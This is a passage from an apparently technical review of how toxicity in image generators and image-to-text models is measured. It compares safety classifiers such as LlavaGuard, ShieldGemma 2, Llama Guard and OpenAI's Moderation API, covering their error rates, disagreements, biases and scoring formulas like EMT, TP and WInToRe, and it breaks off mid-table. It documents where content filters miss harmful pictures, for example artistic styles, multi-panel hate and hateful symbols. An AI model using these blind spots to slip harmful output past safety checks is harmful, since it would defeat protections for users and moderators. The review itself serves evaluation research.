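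The two Wan models had the lowest harm scores, even though they refused least often. They also followed the prompts least faithfully. Across the 11 models, faithfulness has a rank correlation of 0.96 with harm realisation and 0.95 with usability. Much of the correlation is inevitable because every prompt asks for something harmful.

Comparing individual pictures is more informative. After Zhu and colleagues adjusted for the model and the prompt, text quality had the strongest link with harm realisation (0.44), and layout the strongest link with usability (0.43). Better lettering therefore seems to make such pictures more harmful.

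Five raters compared 100 pictures with plain-text versions of the same requests and thought the pictures served the harmful purpose better, especially for fabricated evidence and imitation conversations. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SynCred-Bench* that people identified only 63% of AI-generated misinformation pictures that looked credible.

### What a test needs to catch these pictures

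A test for toxic words and messages has to read the text in a picture, classify that text and judge the picture as a whole. Staniszewski and colleagues used an ordinary OCR program to read text because programs that also interpret the scene tend to output words that are not there. In a toxicity test, that error might mean reporting a slur that the picture does not contain, although an ordinary OCR program may miss a distorted slur. *WeGenBench* reports results from both kinds of program, and a toxicity test could do the same and have people check the disagreements. Comparing the text with a list of slurs using NGramLD would also catch small misspellings, though it would flag some harmless words that differ from a slur by one letter.

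Reading the words in an image is not enough when the meaning depends on the scene, as in dual-implicit toxicity. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 4,370 hateful pictures that use animals or a toy character to stand for groups of people. The best detector, GPT-5.5, recognised 73.9% of the pictures, and all five missed the same 10.4%. Many of the pictures came from source images that did not rely mainly on text, so a text classifier would have had little text to analyse.

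Sometimes the offensive message appears only when several pictures are seen together. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawings from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In one, a wealthy couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the other, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Each scene is fairly ordinary, but together they suggest that the lawyer committed fraud. On modern picture stories of this kind, the image classifier Q16 recognised 34.9% of the hateful sets, while a method that described each whole set before judging it recognised 80.2%.

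Detectors also do better with specific questions about a picture's purpose. Zhu and colleagues tested several on 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones. LlavaGuard recognised 1.6% of the harmful pictures, partly because its usual categories leave out subjects such as medical misinformation. The best specialised detector, Shieldstral, recognised 44.0%. GPT-5.4 recognised 62.6% with a general safety policy, and 90.8% when Zhu and colleagues asked it, for each of the five purposes, whether the relevant content was present, whether it was harmful and whether the presentation supported the harm. They also asked it whether the context made the picture harmless, as in a clear warning.

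GPT-5.4 flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures as toxic with either method, but most of them were ordinary guides, notices and documents. Posters that quote an insult to condemn it would be a harder test, because they contain the same words as the toxic pictures.

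## The classifiers that decide what counts as toxic

Almost every unsafe rate for an image generator comes from an automated judge, because people cannot check enough images by hand. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, generated about a million. A judge can miss unsafe outputs or flag safe ones. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of unsafe outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe outputs it passes.

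### Judges of text

Jigsaw, a Google unit, launched the Perspective API to help websites manage their comment sections. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used it to test language models and clean up training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). The tool gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and researchers choose the score at which a text counts as toxic. Wang and colleagues used 0.5, while the developers of PaliGemma 2 used 0.8.

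The service closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After it closes, nobody will be able to repeat the tests that relied on it. Exact repetition was already difficult because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it, which changed researchers' results.

Researchers can keep their own copies of open models such as Detoxify or the text versions of Llama Guard (from Meta) and ShieldGemma (from Google). *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) combines the last two with WildGuard and counts an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three models flag it. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for borderline texts (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026).

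These safety models judge whether a text breaks a safety policy, whereas the Perspective API mainly detects offensive language, so none of them is a direct replacement. Researchers who score the same captions with both kinds of tool before the end of December could at least estimate how new results relate to old ones.

### Judges of images

Many tools for judging images are classifiers trained on labelled pictures. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares several. NudeNet was trained from scratch on photographs to recognise nudity. LAION's NSFW Detector and the Multi-Headed Detector each use a small trained layer to classify a picture from its CLIP vector. LAION's detector was trained on web pictures and the Multi-Headed Detector on AI-generated ones.

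Such classifiers usually produce a score, so the unsafe rate depends on the threshold. *SafeVision* (2025) used 0.8 for LAION's detector, 0.5 for a nudity score and 0.9 for a weapons classifier. A score of 0.7 would therefore count as unsafe for nudity but safe under the other two thresholds.

Stable Diffusion's safety filter stores CLIP vectors for 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "porn", and flags a picture whose vector is too similar to any of them. The Q16 classifier compares a picture with two vectors, one for morally positive and one for morally negative content. Its developers adjusted these vectors to separate pictures according to people's ratings. Q16 does not cover sexual content, so researchers often pair it with NudeNet, as *SafeR-CLIP* did in 2025.

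Newer classifiers are vision-language models that take a written policy as input along with the picture. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes one that returns a verdict, a category and a short explanation. Its policy lists what pictures may and may not show in each of nine categories, and an operator can change these lists, for instance to allow pictures of cannabis in a country where it is legal. To train the model to follow the policy, Helff and colleagues took pictures labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to permit the pictures' category, and changed the label to safe.

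ShieldGemma 2, which Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, introduced, answers one question about a picture: does it violate this policy? The judge's score comes from the log-likelihoods $LL$ that the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No":

$$\frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{LL(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha}$$

With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". A larger $T$ makes the score less extreme, and $\alpha$ pulls it towards 0.5 when both words have low probability. The default policies cover explicit sexual content, violence or gore, and dangerous content. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that results are very sensitive to the wording of the policy.

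Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations about pictures rather than pictures alone. Like LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, it has downloadable weights, so anyone with a copy can keep using the same version. OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon's Rekognition are online services, so their owners can change them or close them, as Google is doing with the Perspective API.

### How far the judges disagree

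Friedrich and colleagues ran four judges on the same pictures, and the table shows the share each judge flagged. The last two columns cover pictures from two versions of the same model, one trained without flagged images and the other trained on a set in which 1.2% of the images were flagged.

| Judge | Training images | Real photographs | Output, 0% model | Output, 1.2% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
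| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 0.9% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 2.4% | 1.2% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 11.0% |

Which judge flags the most images depends on the set being judged. Llama Guard flagged by far the most training images but the smallest share of the 1.2% model's output, so researchers cannot convert one judge's rate into another's by multiplying by a fixed number.

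Differences in policy explain only part of the gap. The Stable Diffusion filter looks for sexual content, while LlavaGuard covers nine categories, so the filter should flag fewer pictures. But of the 0% model's pictures, the filter flagged 9.2%, while LlavaGuard classified only 5.1% as nudity or sexual content.

The other three classifiers each passed between 87.5% and 98.8% of the training images that LlavaGuard rated safe, but most of these images are harmless and easy to agree on. Agreement was much lower on the 96,000 images that LlavaGuard flagged. The published percentages imply that ShieldGemma 2 also flagged roughly 45% of them, Llama Guard 35% and the Stable Diffusion filter 30%.

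Even so, all four judges ranked the main training conditions alike, and the relative increase from the 0% model to the 1.2% model was between 19% and 30%, depending on the judge. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the absolute rates. One comparison does depend on the judge. With filtered training data, LlavaGuard flagged fewer pictures as unsafe with the CLIP text encoder than with the original one, while the Stable Diffusion filter flagged 9.2% with both.

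*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar result for violence. Scores from GPT-4o and Q16 had a correlation of 0.94 across many models and settings. The correlation is between rates, so the two judges could still disagree about many individual pictures. The study also used a second judge for nudity, because its method used NudeNet to steer the generator. Judging the results with NudeNet alone would have rewarded pictures for satisfying NudeNet rather than for being safe.

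### Tests by the judges' own developers

Developers' tests tend to favour their own classifier. On Helff and colleagues' 824 test samples, their larger LlavaGuard model had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 91%, while Llama Guard 3 Vision detected only 0.56% of the unsafe pictures. That is hard to reconcile with Friedrich and colleagues' study, in which Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 9% to 13% of pictures. The two studies, both of which Friedrich and Helff worked on, probably gave it different instructions.

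On Google's test set, LlavaGuard found every violent picture, but only 37% of its violence flags were correct. About a third of the pictures were violent, so it must have flagged roughly four fifths of the others. ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 80% and a recall of 90%. LlavaGuard's default policy is broader than Google's, which forbids only "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous" violence. When LlavaGuard was given Google's policy as its instructions, its precision rose only to 40%, so it may not have fully adapted to the narrower definition.

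Google's documents also contradict each other on LlavaGuard's recall for dangerous content under its original policy, which is 100% in the technical report and 47% in the model card. The figures for sexual content and violence are the same in both.

When Zeng and colleagues relabelled part of the UnsafeBench test set under Google's policy, they labelled as safe many pictures that Qu and colleagues had labelled unsafe. The same classification could therefore be correct under one set of labels and wrong under the other.

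Some pictures are hard to classify, even for people. Three researchers on Qu and colleagues' team labelled 12,932 pictures as safe, unsafe or unusable. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss's kappa, was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then tested eight classifiers on the 10,146 usable pictures. The table shows some of their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

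| Judge | Kind of content | Real pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | sexual | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| NSFW Detector | sexual | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | sexual | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Multi-Headed Detector | sexual | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Q16 | violence | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4V | violence | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Q16 | hate | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4V | hate | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Most of these classifiers did worse on AI-generated images. The Multi-Headed Detector, which was trained on such images, did better. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on real images often missed nudity and violence in an artistic style. This matters because toxicity research often uses classifiers trained on photographs to label paintings and fantasy scenes.

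Q16 and GPT-4V score low on hate for different reasons. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Fifty-eight hateful pictures were missed by both, including some that showed neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

GPT-4V's results also depended on its instructions. Its overall F1 score was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues only asked whether a picture was safe, and up to 0.71 when they added definitions. Zhang and colleagues found that definitions alone gave unreliable results for categories that a model's safety training had not covered. They found that explaining why a picture was risky worked better.

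### How the judges compare with people

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three judges against human ratings. The 1,500 pictures came from five open models given either ordinary news captions or prompts for one of five kinds of harmful content. Eight people rated how sexual, violent, stereotyped, hateful or suggestive of self-harm the pictures were, on a scale from "no" to "extreme". Each picture received at least four ratings, and a rating of "mild" or higher counted as unsafe.

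The table shows agreement between the raters (Fleiss's kappa), followed by each judge's precision and recall. All three judges flagged a picture if its score exceeded 0.5.

| Kind of content | Agreement | OpenAI Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.85 | 98.2% / 30.4% | 64.7% / 70.7% | 10.0% / 20.1% |
| Violence | 0.85 | 93.4% / 68.6% | 93.7% / 63.4% | 59.3% / 37.2% |
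| Self-harm | 0.80 | 93.3% / 14.9% | 17.5% / 64.9% | 9.4% / 58.5% |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 | 5.2% / 8.2% | 0% / 0% | 9.9% / 31.7% |
| Hate speech | 0.61 | 3.5% / 4.3% | 100% / 6.8% | 22.4% / 56.0% |

Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe the tools as having high precision and low recall. That is true of OpenAI's tool on sexual content, violence and self-harm, and of Rekognition on hate speech, but not of ShieldGemma, which had low precision in four of the five categories.

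ShieldGemma's precision for sexual content was 10% in this study, compared with 88% on Google's own test. About 12% of the study's pictures were sexual, so flagging pictures at random would have given a precision of about 12%. A narrower policy would lower ShieldGemma's recall but should not make its precision worse than that of random flagging, so the study may have run the model incorrectly.

OpenAI's tool missed most sexual pictures mainly because its threshold was too high. Given a random sexual picture and a random non-sexual one, the tool scores the sexual one higher 92% of the time, and the figure for self-harm is 95%. A lower threshold would therefore find many more of these pictures but also raise some false alarms. For hate speech the figure is 49%, no better than chance, so no threshold would help. The tool has no category for hateful pictures or stereotypes, so Giakoumoglou and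 colleagues used its highest score in any other category.

A classifier can match human labels on most pictures and still miss most of the unsafe ones. Leng and colleagues chose the Moderation API because it matched human labels on 89% of 400 generated pictures, compared with 74% for the Multi-Headed Detector and 59% for the Stable Diffusion filter. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test, the API matched the labels for sexual content on about 91% of the pictures but missed 70% of the sexual ones. The agreement was high because most of the pictures were not sexual.

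More seriously, OpenAI's tool ranked the models differently than the human raters did. The table covers pictures generated from prompts for sexual content. The raters saw 50 pictures per model, while the tool classified the full set.

| Model | Unsafe according to people | Flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 10.4% |
| AbsoluteReality | 54% | 45.8% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50% | 32.6% |
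| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% |
| SDXL | 32% | 10.6% |

FLUX.1-dev had the highest rate according to people but was tied for the lowest according to the tool. If few of the flags were wrong, the tool found about 85% of AbsoluteReality's sexual pictures but only 16% of FLUX.1-dev's. AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL are community versions of older models, advertised as able to draw explicit pictures, so their pictures may have been more graphic and easier to detect. There was a similar problem with violence. People considered 98% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures from violent prompts unsafe, but Rekognition flagged 77% and OpenAI's tool flagged 33%.

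A judge's ranking is therefore more trustworthy for versions of one model than for different models. In their training experiment, Friedrich and colleagues compared versions whose pictures probably had a similar style, and four judges confirmed the order. They based their finding that newer models are less safe on a comparison of 17 different models using only LlavaGuard, so part of that trend could come from LlavaGuard recognising unsafe content more easily in some models' pictures than in others.

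### A violence judge that detects protests

High accuracy is not useful if a classifier has learned to detect the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues trained three image classifiers for pornography, blood and violence. For the violence classifier, they used 11,659 photographs of protests and 29,105 of other scenes, such as crowds in stadiums. The classifier's 92.3% accuracy therefore measures how well it distinguishes protests from other scenes.

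Such a classifier could flag a peaceful march and miss a picture of one person strangling another. Wang and colleagues used it to score image generators, so some of the "toxic" pictures they counted may just show demonstrations. The photographs came from the UCLA Protest Image Dataset, which includes people's ratings of how violent each protest looks. Training on those ratings would have produced a better measure of violence, but only of violence at protests.

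Protests make up more than half of the "toxic" pictures in the test for image-to-text models. Here they lower the measured toxicity rate instead of raising it, because models rarely write toxic captions for them. Without the protest pictures, BLIP2's rate would rise from 40% to about 84%.

The blood classifier could have reached some of its 99% accuracy by recognising differences between its two sources of pictures, such as image quality, rather than blood. Wang and colleagues collected 1,305 bloody pictures from the web and took 2,000 bloodless ones from a dataset for detecting pornography. Testing the classifier on bloody and bloodless pictures from the same source would show whether it relied on such differences.

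### Correcting an unsafe rate for the judge's errors

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true unsafe rate from the observed one. Let $r$ be the true rate. The judge correctly flags a share $\text{sensitivity}\times r$ of all outputs and wrongly flags a share $(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-r)$. The observed rate $q$ is the sum of the two:

$$q=\text{sensitivity}\times r+(1-\text{specificity})(1-r)$$

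Solving for $r$ gives

$$r=\frac{q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98. An observed rate of 20% then means a true rate of $(0.20+0.98-1)/(0.60+0.98-1)=0.18/0.58$, or about 31%. An observed rate of 1% gives a negative number, because false alarms alone would produce 2%, so the result cannot be distinguished from zero.

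| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 1% observed | True rate if 5% observed | True rate if 20% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.98 | below zero | 5.2% | 31.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | below zero | 3.4% | 20.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | below zero | below zero | 20.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | below zero | below zero | 12.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.999 | 3.0% | 16.4% | 66.6% |

Specificity matters most when unsafe pictures are rare, because there are many safe pictures to flag by mistake, but missed pictures matter more when unsafe ones are common. The last row resembles how OpenAI's tool performs on sexual content, where the observed rate can be low even when the true rate is much higher.

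The two kinds of error can also cancel out. The published figures imply that Rekognition flagged about 200 of the 1,500 pictures as sexual, or 13.3%, which is close to the 12.2% the raters found. Yet it missed 29% of the sexual pictures, and 35% of its flags were wrong. The errors would no longer cancel out if sexual pictures were rarer. If only 1% of pictures were sexual, and Rekognition still missed the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of the others, about one flag in eight would be correct.

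The correction makes filtering look more effective in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment. LlavaGuard had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of about 90.3% on Helff and colleagues' test set. If those figures also apply to pictures generated from unsafe prompts, the rate of unsafe output falls from 18.3% to 10.5% for the filtered model, and from 22.8% to 16.0% for the model trained on data with 1.2% flagged images. Filtering would then remove about a third of the unsafe output instead of a fifth. The uncorrected figures understate the effect because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates, which shrinks the relative difference between them.

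These figures clearly do not apply to harmless prompts. LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of the pictures from those prompts, so its specificity there must be around 99% or better. The difference probably arises because Helff and colleagues' test set contains many more borderline pictures.

A judge's error rates must therefore be measured on pictures like those in the study. Researchers could have people label a random sample from each model and each type of prompt, including pictures the judge did not flag. The sample must be large when the unsafe rate is low. Among 100 safe pictures, a judge with a specificity of 98% would wrongly flag two on average, and one with 99.5% would usually flag none or one, so 100 pictures are too few to distinguish the two judges reliably. The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for damaged pictures as for others, though judges often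 label damaged pictures safe.

### Who is in the picture, and who decides

A classifier whose error rates differ between groups of people can make a model look biased when it isn't, or hide a real bias. Suppose 5% of a model's pictures of women and 5% of its pictures of men are unsafe, and the classifier catches 80% of the unsafe pictures in both groups. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the safe pictures of women but only 2% of the safe pictures of men, the measured unsafe rates will be 13.5% for women and 5.9% for men.

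Helff et al., Zeng et al., and Giakoumoglou et al. report accuracy by type of content, but their results don't show whether the classifiers make more mistakes on pictures of women or of people with dark skin. Readers therefore have to weigh the evidence of bias in image generators case by case.

The evidence that models sexualise women comes from human raters as well as classifiers. In Hao and colleagues' study, raters also found pictures of women more often sexualised than the prompt called for. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared pictures before and after changing the starting noise, so a constant rate of false alarms would largely cancel out. They also measured bare skin, which gives a second check. A classifier that is more sensitive to revealing clothes on women than on men could still have exaggerated the gap.

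The evidence on nationality and skin tone is weaker. In the study of Stable Diffusion, a classifier gave pictures of Latin American women much higher "sexy" scores than pictures of British women. The model may have drawn Latin American women in more sexualised ways, the classifier may have associated their appearance with sexualised pictures, or both. The same explanations are possible for the pictures that Stable Diffusion's filter replaced with black rectangles. People from several countries could help separate the two causes by rating the same pictures without seeing the scores.

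Human raters bring their own assumptions. All eight of Giakoumoglou and colleagues' raters had a Greek cultural background, which may have made them agree more than a mixed group would. They still disagreed about some pictures, such as a rally with British flags, which could look patriotic or hostile to outsiders. Their agreement of 0.61 on hate speech is therefore probably higher than raters from around the world would reach. The UnsafeBench researchers labelled every picture themselves, partly to spare others from seeing disturbing material.

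Human judgments also shape the classifiers trained on them. LlavaGuard was trained on labels that people assigned under a default policy, while Google used Gemini 2 Flash to label the training images for ShieldGemma 2. Labeling with a model saves time, but ShieldGemma 2 may reproduce Gemini's mistakes and its standard for what is offensive. Google limited the training data to English, so the classifier may also be less reliable with symbols and customs that are rare in English-language material.

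Helff and colleagues also asked people to check LlavaGuard's verdicts on pictures from several collections, and the participants agreed with 88% of the verdicts. Seeing the verdicts first may have influenced their answers. Having people from different countries label the pictures without seeing a verdict would test LlavaGuard more strictly and show whose standards it follows.

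## The formulas that turn judgments into a toxicity score

Once a judge has scored a model's outputs, researchers combine thousands of scores into one figure. They use several formulas, and the choice of formula can change which model looks safest. All the formulas start from $N$ prompts, $K$ outputs per prompt, and a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for each output. For an image-to-text model, the "prompt" is a picture.

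The invented example below has four prompts with four outputs each. An output counts as toxic if its score is above the threshold $\tau = 0.5$.

| Prompt | Score of the prompt | Scores of its four outputs | Highest output score | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.80 | 3 |
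| D | 0.90 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |

### The basic scores

Two common scores come from research on text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, had five language models continue about 100,000 sentence openings, 25 times each. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts:

$$\mathrm{EMT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\,s(y_{i,k})$$

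Here $y_{i,k}$ is output number $k$ for prompt $i$. In the example, EMT is $(0.10+0.90+0.80+0.40)/4=0.55$.

Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one toxic output in $K$ tries:

$$\mathrm{TP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\max_{k}\,s(y_{i,k})>\tau\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Prompts B and C each have a toxic output, so TP is 50%.

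The plain share of toxic outputs takes no account of which prompt an output belongs to:

$$\mathrm{share}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[s(y_{i,k})>\tau\right]$$

Four of the 16 outputs are toxic, so the unsafe rate is 25%. Most image studies report this rate. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a test of language models in several languages, also reports average toxicity, the mean of all output scores without any threshold. In the example, it is 0.30.

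The four figures differ because they measure different things. Prompt C produced three toxic outputs and prompt B only one, but both count the same towards TP. The plain share reflects this difference but does not show whether the toxic outputs come from a few prompts or many.

A high EMT does not necessarily mean severe content, although EMT is often described as a measure of the worst case. The Perspective API's score is the probability that a reader would find the text toxic, so an obvious but mild insult can score higher than a vicious threat worded ambiguously.

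Some judges answer only yes or no, so every score is 1 or 0. EMT then equals TP, and average toxicity equals the share of outputs judged toxic, so reporting both metrics in either pair adds no information.

### Why more outputs per prompt raise the score

If every output has the same chance $p$ of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic output in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

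| Chance per output | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 25 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The same model can thus have a TP of 5% or 99%, depending only on how many outputs the researchers generate. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, points out that EMT also rises with the number of outputs. Gehman and colleagues also let five models write without a prompt. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had an EMT of 0.65 among 100 texts, and most of the five models exceeded 0.9 within 1,000.

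A model can therefore have a high TP even if few of its outputs are toxic. GPT-2 had a TP of 48% on non-toxic prompts at $K=25$. If every prompt carried the same risk, only 2.6% of the texts would have had to be toxic to produce that TP. If the prompts that produced any toxic text had produced it every time, 48% of the texts would have been toxic. Stable Diffusion had a TP of 23.3% on the toxic prompts of Wang and colleagues, with ten images per prompt, so anywhere from 2.3% to 23.3% of its images could have been toxic.

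Wang and colleagues offer a proof that TP tends to 1 as $K$ grows. That holds only if every prompt can produce a toxic output. When prompt $i$ has its own risk $p_i$, the expected TP is

$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^K$$

and its limit is the share of prompts whose risk is above zero. Differences between prompts also keep TP well below the values in the table. In the test by Friedrich and colleagues with 16 images per prompt, for example, TP was 43%, not the 93% that equal risk for every prompt would have given.

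The dependence on $K$ makes it hard to compare studies, but it can also be useful. If a service shows four pictures per request, TP at $K=4$ estimates how often a request yields at least one toxic picture, which the plain share cannot do. Researchers can also calculate TP for a smaller number of tries $k$ from data they already have. If $c_i$ of the $K$ outputs for prompt $i$ are toxic, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a toxic one is

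$$1-\binom{K-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}$$

Averaged over the four example prompts, this gives 25% for one try, 37.5% for two, 43.8% for three and 50% for four. The figure for one try always equals the plain share of toxic images. The calculation does not work for more tries than there are images per prompt, since ten images are little evidence of what would happen with 100.

A large $K$ also increases the effect of the judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, a model that never produces anything toxic will have a TP of 22% at $K=25$. The maximum has the same weakness, since one false alarm is enough to set it.

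*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to prompts instead of outputs. It estimates each prompt's own risk, then asks how likely it is that at least one of $n$ future prompts has a risk above some level $r$:

$$1-\Pr[\,p_i\le r\,]^n$$

Suppose 1% of prompts produce toxic output more than half the time. A batch of 100 new prompts then has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test prompts match future ones, but it reveals dangerous prompts that a low average would hide.

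### How WInToRe works

Wang and colleagues had four objections to EMT and TP. The two scores can point in different directions, they do not reflect how many of the $K$ outputs are toxic, they depend on $K$ and the threshold, and they leave out the toxicity of the input. Their replacement is WInToRe, short for "Wasserstein-based Hyperparameter Insensitive Toxicity Reflection". It uses $M$ thresholds $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_M$ instead of one:

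$$\mathrm{WInToRe}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(I(\tau_m)-O(\tau_m)\bigr)$$

Here $I(\tau)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\tau$, and $O(\tau)$ is the share of outputs that do. WInToRe is the average difference between the two shares. It lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

The table shows the calculation for the invented example at four thresholds and how much the plain share and TP depend on the threshold.

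| Threshold | Toxic inputs | Toxic outputs | Difference | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 37.5% | 0.125 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.125 | 50% |

The average of the four differences is 0.125. With 20 thresholds (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95), WInToRe is 0.175.

That is also the mean input score minus the mean output score, $0.475-0.30$. The match is no accident. An output with a score of 0.70 is above 70% of all possible thresholds between 0 and 1, so it counts as toxic at 70% of them. In general,

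$$\int_0^1\mathbb{1}[s>\tau]\,d\tau=s$$

Averaging over many evenly spaced thresholds therefore gives back the original score, and the whole formula becomes

$$\mathrm{WInToRe}\;\to\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(x_i)-\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(y_{i,k})$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is the score of prompt $i$. If the thresholds are $0, 1/M, 2/M$ and so on, the formula in effect rounds every score up to the next multiple of $1/M$, so WInToRe can differ from the simple subtraction by up to $1/M$. This is 0.05 for $M=20$, the value in the example command that Wang and colleagues published with their code.

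### The link to the Wasserstein distance

The name refers to the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two equally long lists of scores, one can sort both lists, pair the scores in order and average the absolute differences. If $X$ is the score of a random input and $Y$ the score of a random output, the distance is

$$W_1=\int_0^1\left|\Pr[X>\tau]-\Pr[Y>\tau]\right|d\tau\;\ge\;\left|\int_0^1\left(\Pr[X>\tau]-\Pr[Y>\tau]\right)d\tau\right|=\left|\,\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]\,\right|$$

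The inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel out on the right but not on the left. With enough thresholds, the size of WInToRe therefore never exceeds the distance. The two are equal if the inputs are at least as toxic as the outputs at every threshold, as in the example, where both are 0.175.

WInToRe and the distance can also differ widely. If every input scores 0.5 and half the outputs score 0 and half score 1, WInToRe is 0 but the distance is 0.5. Wang and colleagues also prove that WInToRe is at least about $\delta\Pr[X>\delta]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$ for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. In the example with $\delta=0.5$, this bound guarantees only that the score is at least −0.05.

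Neither the distance nor WInToRe accounts for which prompt led to which output. In the example, prompt B is harmless (0.20) but produced the most toxic output (0.90), and prompt D's own toxicity (0.90) offsets this in the totals. Testing whether a model adds toxicity to harmless prompts requires comparing each output with its own prompt, as Hao and colleagues did with harm amplification.

### What WInToRe can and cannot tell apart

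The input term is the same for every model tested on the same prompts, so it shifts all the scores equally, and WInToRe ranks the models by average output toxicity alone. WInToRe's expected value doesn't depend on $K$, which is an advantage over TP, but average toxicity and the plain share have the same advantage.

Comparing scores across different sets of prompts is misleading. A model scores about 0 whether it turns harmless prompts into harmless pictures or toxic prompts into equally toxic ones. A model with perfectly harmless output can score 0.9 on very toxic prompts but hardly more than 0.1 on mild ones, because the mean input score sets the upper limit.

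The highest toxicity score cannot be recovered from WInToRe, because WInToRe averages over all outputs. Wang and colleagues argue that it reflects EMT, TP and the plain share all at once, because the average includes every output, even the most toxic one. But four outputs with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same mean as four outputs that all score 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, TP is 100% for the first set and 0% for the second, while WInToRe is the same for both.

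The subtraction also mixes two scales. For image generators, the Perspective API scores the prompts, and three image classifiers score the pictures. For image-to-text models, the classifiers score the input pictures, and the API scores the output text. A prompt score of 0.3 for rude wording and a picture score of 0.3 for blood do not represent equal toxicity, so a WInToRe of 0 does not mean that a model has preserved the toxicity of its input.

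The table shows how the two scores compare for the six image generators that Wang and colleagues tested. WInToRe is in percent.

| Model | TP, toxic prompts | WInToRe, toxic prompts | WInToRe, provocative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 8.1% | 81.4 | −8.6 |
| DALLE-Mage | 10.2% | 81.0 | −7.3 |
| OFA | 19.1% | 80.6 | −7.4 |
| LAFITE | 21.5% | 79.3 | −6.5 |
| CLIP-GEN | 22.9% | 80.0 | 1.2 |
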